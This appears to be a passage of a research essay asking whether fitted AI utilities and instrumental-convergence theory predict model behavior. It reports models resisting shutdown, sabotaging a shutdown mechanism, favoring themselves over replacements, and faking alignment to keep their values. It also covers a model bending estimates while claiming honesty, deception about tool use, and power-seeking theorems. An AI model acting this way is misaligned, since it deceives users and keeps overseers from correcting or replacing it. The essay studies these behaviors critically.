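The models had room to improve on the writing tasks, since they did better when urged to try hard. On standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, however, Ackerman reports in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* that such urging made no difference. The researchers also found no reliable benefit from high-ranked prizes on tests of this kind, but we can learn little from that if the models were already doing their best.

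A commenter on Ackerman's post suggested the models could tell the prizes were fake. Ackerman replied that models wrote worse when the prize was harmful, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, even though the promise had the same format. He added that when the models reasoned before writing, they rarely expressed suspicion. But a model trained to avoid bioweapons might write worse after reading about them even if it didn't believe anyone would fund them, which weakens his first point.

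Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence against disbelief in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted toward the side that favored the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million spots and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, under the 40 million threshold, while insisting that it was being honest.

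So a promised donation can influence a model's answer. But the giraffe question made it obvious which answers would trigger the donation, while a model writing an essay had to work out how to impress the judges. The two studies also used mostly different models, so disbelief in the promised donation could still explain some of the result in the writing contests.

A plea for more effort improved the models' writing, which suggests they weren't already doing their best. If effort had no downside, a maximizer would do its best for any prize it preferred to nothing, which may include saving one jellyfish, though several models rank that near the bottom. If effort lowers utility, the prize should matter. For example, extra effort that raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and lowers utility by 0.2 units is worthwhile for a prize worth 3 units, since 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, but not for one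 worth 1 unit. The models' failure to write better for prizes they valued more therefore counts against the fitted utilities as a guide to effort, provided that the models believed the promise and thought extra effort would help them win.

The models may have preferred no prize to some of the prizes offered. A nationwide ban on abortion was the lowest-ranked policy for at least five of the seven models, and a maximizer that disliked it enough would try to lose. In the 10 percent of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the high-ranked side won 57.3 percent of the time. Ackerman attributes this to the policy prizes, because models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low. He noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and larger gaps didn't reliably produce more wins overall, so the pattern needs a new test.

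Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate the models. That is the simplest reading of their data, though they didn't test the most advanced models. Training to be helpful may instead push a model toward a standard level of effort, whatever the prize. Both explanations fit the same essays, but they could lead to different forecasts for a model with weaker helpfulness training.

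### Advice, refusals and persistence

Models' preferences closely predicted their donation advice in a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The rankings from the models' preferences and their advice were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

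"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, so this only tests transfer to a similar setting. Refusals are a better test, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of them also gave different reasons for refusing, describing the donation as a personal decision in 96 to 99 percent of refusals about their favorite recipients but only 51 to 61 percent of refusals about those they liked least.

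The link between models' preferences and their behavior mostly disappeared when the models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and said that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. Even for the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between its most and least preferred recipients. On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, no model showed a clear effect, but these tests covered only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

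Betley and colleagues found a stronger link in an exploratory test of persistence. They told models to send bitcoin to various recipients, using a payment tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before stopping. The number of attempts rose with the model's stated preference for donations to that recipient. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used fewer than twenty recipients, so the weakest correlation could be due to chance. Models may also stop sooner when a payment looks questionable, which might explain part of the pattern.

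How much an AI favors a recipient may affect its behavior more when its task is to pay that recipient than when the payment is a prize for unrelated work. To use fitted utilities, a forecaster would have to know which situation the AI was in, and no utility function over outcomes contains that information.

Preferences can also fail to transfer when other players are involved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models care about a partner's payoff and about the environment, first from the kind of one-off choices that economists and psychologists use to measure people's preferences, and then from play in strategic games. Both weights were lower in the games, and the weight on the environment was much lower. Forecasts based on the one-off choices would therefore have predicted greener choices than the models made in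 the games.

### Making models do the task they choose

Economists trust a person's choice more when the person has to live with it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 20 models by making them start whichever task they picked. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version twice as long, such as converting 40 temperatures or 80. For tasks of a given length, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

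The experiment shows what models choose when they have to act on the choice. It doesn't show whether they work less hard on tasks they avoid, and it is unclear whether 80 conversions are a comparable burden for a model and a person.

In a more direct test of transfer, Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then had an AI turn some of the results into questions that would call for similar writing. When given a choice between these questions and real ones from the website Quora, nearly every model liked the questions based on free writing best. For a typical model, the gap between its favorite and least favorite categories implied a 97 percent chance of choosing the favorite. Style may explain part of this, since the models also preferred well-written questions.

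But what the models chose to write about didn't predict what they did with free time and a computer. Of 400 free-writing essays, 336 were contemplative, on themes like memory and silence. When given web access and the ability to run programs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

The order of the options also affected choices. On the questions, six of the 20 models favored one position so strongly that they would pick the option in that position at least about 76 percent of the time when the options were equally attractive. Wang and colleagues removed this bias when they estimated preferences, but a forecaster predicting a single real choice would have to include it.

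### Does a model act on the beliefs it reports?

Predicting a choice under uncertainty with the maximizer model requires the AI's beliefs as well as its utilities. The obvious way to learn those beliefs is to ask the AI. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers match the beliefs behind a model's actions. They gave models information about patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In separate conversations, they asked the models to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide.

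Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of disease for each of 200 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 40 of the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill but only 20 of the others do, the diagnoses contain information that the reported probabilities left out. This couldn't happen, whatever the model's utility function, if its choices depended on the patients' condition only through the probabilities it reported.

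The researchers found such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though the amount was usually small. Adding the model's action to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. In most combinations, the models' choices also moved in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose, as a maximizer's choices should.

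Reported beliefs are therefore usable for the stronger models, with some loss of accuracy. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) builds on this approach by combining reported beliefs with a utility function estimated from choices, so that researchers can tell whether a bad decision came from a factual mistake or an unwanted preference. If the model based its choice on a different belief from the one it reported, some of the factual mistake will look like a preference.

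### Running the system and counting what it does

A developer that already has a model can predict its behavior by watching it in realistic situations, without estimating its utilities or beliefs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted several kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. They used the rate of misbehavior in the simulation to forecast the rate after release.

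The researchers tested 20 kinds of misbehavior across several models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. One alternative method used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods applied, simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the alternative.

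Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some misbehaviors are always much more common than others. A simpler baseline assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but not on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed substantially, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

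The worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which developers may be able to fix.

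An AI that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own records, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, and about 5 percent of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real conversations.

For agents that use computers, the simulation also has to supply the results of their actions without letting them damage anything, so the researchers had another AI imitate those results. An AI judge trying to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time when the imitating AI had access to the original conversation, the relevant code and other aids, and 11.6 percent of the time when it had no aids.

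Simulation is weakest for rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show what a model would do with abilities that no earlier model had. Those are the cases that worry MIRI, and its forecasts about them rely on assumptions about goals.

### Training a second model to make the forecast

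A developer can also train one AI to predict another. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) applies this to models that reason at length before answering. For each training prompt, researchers record one chain of reasoning, then run the model on related prompts and measure some feature of its behavior, such as how often it gives the same answer. They train the forecaster to predict that measurement from the recorded chain. The trained forecaster needs only one run of the model, whereas measuring the behavior directly takes many.

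The forecaster can use any pattern in the model's reasoning that predicts behavior, even if that reasoning is a misleading account of how the model reached its answer.

*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses a model's internal activity instead of its words. Before the model answers, a second network predicts the model's internal activity during the answer. Simple classifiers then use the predicted activity to estimate whether the answer will show a behavior such as deception. The predicted activity helped predict behavior on new prompts. Training the second network on a wider range of prompts improved its predictions of activity, even for collections of prompts it had never trained on. This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

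A forecaster trained on examples of an AI's behavior can learn to predict habits that no utility function describes, such as a bias toward the first option. But it may do badly in situations unlike those examples. A correct utility function would be more useful in those situations if the AI still pursued the same goals.

### A fair contest between the methods

Williams and colleagues compared simulation with other methods, but not with a fitted utility function, and the studies of preferences didn't test simulation. A fair comparison would give each method the same model, number of queries and deadline. The number of queries matters because Zhou and Ackerman typically asked each model about 9,100 questions to fit utilities for a single group of outcomes, and a simulation with 9,100 runs might also be quite accurate.

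Each team would publish its forecasts before anyone ran the test cases. The team using the utility function would also have to commit to its auxiliary assumptions, including what the AI believes, what its options are, whether effort lowers its utility, and which outcomes it considers worse than nothing. The simulation team couldn't run the AI on the test cases, since that would be measuring its behavior rather than forecasting it.

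The baselines should include predicting that a model will act like the same developer's previous model, and predicting that it will act like other companies' models. The second could be hard to beat, because two models' rankings of question categories typically had a correlation of about 0.79 in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, so a forecaster could often predict one model's preferences from another's.

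The organizers should report each method's completeness, the share of the baseline's avoidable error that it removes, separately for different distances from the original data. A test might start with new pairs of outcomes, move on to advice and refusals, then to effort on long tasks, and finally to situations where the AI has new powers. Simulation would probably predict best wherever the organizers can reproduce the situation well, much as role-players predicted better than game theorists in Kesten Green's research. The utility function has its best chance of beating simulation in situations where the AI has new powers.

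In the hardest round, the teams would predict the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet. The simulation team would have to run its predecessor instead, and the utility team would have to predict how the new model's preferences will differ. Both teams could publish forecasts before training begins and score them after release.

Researchers can also combine the methods. They could train two copies of a forecaster on the same records of an AI's behavior and give only one of them the AI's fitted utilities. If that copy predicted new behavior better, the utilities would be adding information that the records alone didn't provide. They could do so even if a forecast based only on the utilities was less accurate than simulation in every round.

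## What did the maximizer model forecast about AI, and has it happened?

The best-known forecasts date from 2008, long before any AI existed that could test them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess, so it will try to stop them. It will protect its goal, because it would play less chess if that goal changed. It will also take space, energy and matter, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. Omohundro expected the same behavior from nearly every sufficiently powerful AI, whatever its goal, unless it was designed very carefully.

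The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists five convergent means: staying in existence, keeping current goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the lecture, Omohundro (2007) called the drives tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". If developers trained an AI to accept shutdown and it did, that would not contradict the forecast. Omohundro was more precise about goals, listing cases in which an AI would want to change its own. For example, it might give itself a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, and let others know about it to deter them from attacking.

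### When would a chess robot let someone switch it off?

Suppose the robot gets a utility of 1 for each game it wins and expects to win 100 more if it stays on. Someone reaches for the off switch. If the robot lets them turn it off, it wins no more games. If it resists, it has a 30 percent chance of staying on, so resisting has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30. The model predicts that it will resist. The prediction would be the same if the chance of success were one in a million, because a failed attempt leaves the robot no worse off than not resisting.

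Small changes to the robot's options or goal remove this prediction or reverse it:

| Change to the example | Utility of allowing shutdown | Utility of resisting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | Resist |
| If it cooperates, it has a 90% chance of coming back on after a repair | 90 | 30 | Allow |
| It values wins by any robot, and its replacement would win 120 games | 120 | 114 | Allow |
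| It loses 50 units of utility by disobeying | 0 | −20 | Allow |
| It wanted only to win today's match, and has won | 0 | 0 | Either |

In the third row, resisting scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 120 = 114, because the replacement takes over if the robot fails.

The forecast that an AI will avoid shutdown therefore depends on what the AI wants to happen after shutdown, what it thinks will replace it, and how much it values obedience.

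### A paperclip maximizer that obeys the law

Auxiliary assumptions matter just as much when the AI's goal is both known and alien. The stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it is about as capable as a person and can legally own property and trade. It could buy steel and make 10 million paperclips, or it could steal a larger factory and make 15 million. But if the police catch it stealing, they will shut it down before it makes any.

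If the AI has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, theft yields 7.5 million paperclips on average, so the model predicts that the AI will obey the law. It predicts theft once that chance falls below one in three. At 20 percent, for example, theft yields an average of 12 million. If the law didn't let an AI own anything, honest trade would yield nothing, so theft would be worthwhile at any chance of success.

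In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), Peter Salib and a co-author propose letting sufficiently capable AIs make contracts, hold property and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that the AIs gain more from cooperating with people than from fighting them.

Critics can reply that a much more capable AI would be harder to catch. It might trade honestly where the police are watching and steal elsewhere. Defenders of the proposal answer that societies change their rules when cheating starts to pay, as schools have had to do since students began using chatbots for homework. Both sides can accept that the AI is a maximizer whose only goal is paperclips. Their forecasts differ because they disagree about policing, law and how capable the AI will be, none of which the maximizer model specifies.

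### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

A forecaster who doesn't know an AI's goal can ask what most goals would lead it to do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made this question precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their AI moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the best possible plan. They take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it in every possible way. An action "tends" to be optimal if it is optimal under at least as many shuffles as the alternative is.

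Suppose an AI will settle permanently in one of ten states, each with a different reward, and cares only about its long-run reward. One state is being switched off, and the AI can reach any of the other nine if it stays on. If we list every way to shuffle the ten rewards among the states, being off has the highest reward in a tenth of them, so staying on is optimal in the other nine tenths.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 0.5 on average, while an agent that can pick the better of two gets 0.67. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options usually give an agent more power, and that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown in many environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor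 keeping the character alive, although few of them resemble the game's score.

Turner and his co-authors conjectured, but did not prove, that an AI would take resources from people. They also noted that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that developers try to choose good rewards rather than arbitrary ones. Later theorems, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes, cover more kinds of decision-maker. In one, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár concluded that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But *The Veto Variable* warns that the theorems of Turner and his co-authors describe tendencies across many goals, not facts about any particular agent.

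### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants Bostrom the assumption that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, then works out what such an AI would do. He lets the AI care about its actions as well as their outcomes. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to conquer the world, even if it could calculate more digits afterward.

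Gallow proves that, given any two actions, such an AI is as likely to prefer one as the other. If its only decision is whether to shut down or stay on, it is equally likely to prefer either.

He does find three biases in more complicated decisions. The AI tends to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that give it more choices later, and actions that keep its current desires. As an example of the third, suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them so that it will choose A. There are three possible futures, and it keeps its desires in two of them. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the three, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

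Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, better thinking or better technology. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources. Wanting more choices is also different from wanting to survive. Suppose an AI can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same decision again. An AI with random desires will probably play, because playing opens up more possible futures.

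Gallow's results don't contradict those of Turner and colleagues, but rest on a different assumption about what utility can depend on. In Turner and colleagues' model, rewards belong to states, so an AI can't prefer to avoid an action apart from the state it leads to. The assumption about what utility can depend on also determines whether an expensive round trip counts as incoherent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise concludes that the claim has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

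### Thorstad on counting goals

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he has other goals that stop him from robbing a bank.

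He then argues that the same theorems can also predict harmless behavior. Suppose developers replace the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the rest of the world has nine, the best state lies in Dreamland in 90 out of 99 cases, or 91 percent. By the reasoning that predicted shutdown avoidance, most AIs would now choose Dreamland. A defender could answer that a clever AI would see all 90 states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will do, and the original argument relied on that number.

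Thorstad also objects that an AI acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but Thorstad couldn't easily have turned out that way. Whether an AI could easily have had goals that favor resisting shutdown depends on how its developers trained it.

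This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn the theorems into a probability. Training doesn't pick goals by shuffling them, so a forecast needs evidence about what training produces, and Thorstad's evidence on that is thin. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence that GPT-4o can give the right answer, but people who forecast power-seeking expect a very capable AI to be able to do so too, and they doubt that it would act on that answer.

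### Do AI models resist being shut down?

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The models were working through maths problems in a simulated computer system when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often interfered, and some other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so less often.

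Researchers at Google built a similar test to find out why, and described it in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They ran Gemini about 1,000 times in each condition and counted how often it complied at once:

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
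| Same, plus notice that a newer model will replace it and its machine's contents will be erased | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 percent figure overstates Gemini's resistance, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit its answers early. In the last three conditions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time, in about 500 runs each.

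The third and fourth rows make the most useful comparison. An AI that wanted to survive for its own sake would have more reason to resist permanent replacement than a temporary interruption, but Gemini resisted neither. Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs doesn't rule out rare resistance. If Gemini resisted 0.3 percent of the time, the researchers would have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases.

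The last row matches the chess robot that has already won its match. Gemini had no task left to finish, so it had no reason to stay on. The results therefore fit a maximizer whose goals are to complete its task and obey its user, with obedience weighing more once the user makes the priority clear. They fit equally well with the simpler explanation that Gemini was trying to follow conflicting instructions.

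Palisade's follow-up tests complicate this explanation. Clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own. A Palisade researcher added that moving the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the developer's made resistance more common. That is hard to explain by confusion about priorities alone, since companies generally train models to give the developer's instructions more weight.

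In the comments, one critic argued that the Google researchers had explained away the thing they were studying. Gemini had reasoned that it couldn't finish its task if someone shut it down, and that is what instrumental convergence means. Clear instructions outweighed this reasoning, but a developer can't write a clear instruction against every harmful shortcut. Another commenter replied that such reasoning is narrow because it applies to one task and ends with it, whereas the worrying forecast is that training will give AIs a general tendency to preserve themselves. The critic expected the narrow kind to become general as AIs learned to think further ahead, which is a reasonable forecast but not one this experiment tests.

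### Self-preservation or loyalty to a role?

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one, a test that doesn't rely on conflicting instructions. Each model answered every question twice with the same performance scores, once as the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended itself in both roles.

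Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 percent. The highest was 77.7 percent, for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering, and the lowest was 3.5 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that answered at random would score 25 percent, but it would also argue against its own side 25 percent of the time, which the models hardly ever did. Many cited the cost and risk of switching when playing the old system, then dismissed those concerns when playing the new one. They did this most when the new system was less than 2 percentage points better.

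More capable models weren't reliably more biased, though OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 percent, up from 20.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. More reasoning reduced the bias. One of OpenAI's open models scored 69.8 percent with little reasoning and 37.9 percent with a lot. If AIs preserve themselves because they work out that survival is useful, more reasoning should usually increase the bias.

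Role-play may explain these results better. A model that always argues for whichever side it represents, as a lawyer does, would score 100 percent even if it had no goal of surviving. The scenario is also imaginary, so the real model gains nothing by saving the fictional one, and a maximizer that understood this would have no reason to favor either side. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the same models to act as salespeople for the old and new systems. If the bias were just as strong, it would come from the assigned role rather than a goal of survival.

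Other tests invite role-play more openly. The prompts in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) present a "scenario simulation" with two choices and request both the thoughts the model would show users and its "true inner thoughts". A model could easily treat this as a request to write a character with something to hide. Even in the more realistic shutdown test, Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Among the runs in which it didn't comply, it did so in 33 percent of those without an advance instruction and 89 percent of those with one.

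Models could also have learned to resist shutdown from text, since people have written many stories about machines that do. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that this kind of learning is possible. Researchers trained models on answers that treated continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 new conversations. The models objected to shutdown, citing unfinished work and working relationships, although nobody had rewarded them for achieving a goal that shutdown would prevent. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary models learned to resist shutdown this way, and an AI that learned it from fiction could still cause harm. But its resistance would depend on the text it was trained on, so a forecaster who expected it to weigh costs and benefits like a maximizer could be badly wrong about when it would resist.

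### Did believers predict this, or explain it afterward?

The forecast that AIs would protect their goals had its most famous test in late 2024. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus that the company would retrain it in a way that conflicted with its values. The model sometimes acted strategically to keep those values. MIRI later wrote that well-informed people had expected this behavior since the 2000s.

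Skeptics complained that the result would have alarmed the same people whichever way it came out, because they would say that an AI that resists new values can fight its developers and that one that accepts them will let anyone turn it evil. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* by pointing to a 2015 wiki entry on corrigibility that already treated resistance to correction as a central danger. *If Anyone Builds It* dates MIRI's proposal to build corrigible AIs to a 2014 white paper, and Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that AIs would protect their goals.

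That answers the accusation that believers invented the worry after seeing the result. A critic on LessWrong makes a different accusation that is harder to answer. The critic says MIRI treats a model's resistance to correction as confirmation of its theory, but when somebody finds an ordinary explanation, MIRI replies that the theory is about superintelligence and that today's models are too simple to count.

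The critic's best example is an Arbital article that did give a threshold. It predicted that an AI would avoid shutdown by default once it understood that it is a program running on a computer and can't act if someone turns the computer off. Today's models can explain this, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest self-preservation rate of the 23 models.

One defender answered that a sensible AI with today's abilities wouldn't try to fight its developer, because it would lose. That could be true, and the chess robot would make the same choice if resisting had serious drawbacks and was unlikely to work. But unless defenders say beforehand how capable an AI must be before they expect it to resist, they can count resistance as evidence for the theory without ever counting compliance as evidence against it.

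The objection that models often detect that they are being tested also applies to both sides' evidence. If this makes their good behavior uninformative, it does the same for their bad behavior.

Even where the forecast came true, the cause may not be the one the maximizer model describes. Alexander expects training to leave an AI with a jumble of drives, habits and half-learned rules, probably including self-preservation. On his account, an AI could resist correction without having anything like a single utility function. Later research also found that capability explained little of why some models behaved like Claude 3 Opus and others didn't, which is some evidence against the idea that any sufficiently clever AI will reason its way to the same behavior.

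### How the three forecasts score

| Forecast | Made in advance? | How specific? | Did rival accounts predict it? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs will avoid shutdown | Yes, by 2008 | No rate, and usually no threshold | Yes: conflicting instructions, role-play, imitation | Some models resisted in tests, but clear instructions reduced or eliminated it |
| AIs will keep their goals | Yes, by 2008 | Exceptions listed, but no rate or threshold | Partly: imitation, a mixture of drives | Claude 3 Opus sometimes did, but most models in the same study hardly ever did |
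| AIs will seek resources | Yes, by 2008 | No amount, rate or threshold | Yes, when a task needs resources | These tests didn't measure it |

All three predictions were made years before the systems that could test them existed. The one about goals has held up best. A model that only followed instructions would have accepted retraining, so Claude 3 Opus's behavior was more surprising than Gemini's attempts to finish its maths problems. The forecast still failed for most of the other models in that study, though its supporters can argue that those models weren't capable enough.

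As the maximizer model forecast, AI models have sometimes treated shutdown as an obstacle. If the forecast also meant that they would keep resisting after someone told them clearly that shutdown mattered more than the task, it was wrong, at least for the models in Google's test.

The forecast that AIs will seek resources matters most to the fear that they will disempower people, and the tests of shutdown and replacement don't settle it. Any competent worker would use more computing power if a task required it, so a test has to look for resource-seeking beyond the task's needs. Researchers could give an AI a task whose requirements are known and let it take as much money or computing power as it liked. An AI that cared only about the task would take what it needed plus a margin for error, while one with other goals that outlast the task would have a reason to keep a surplus. The theory's defenders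 could say beforehand how much they expect the AI to take.
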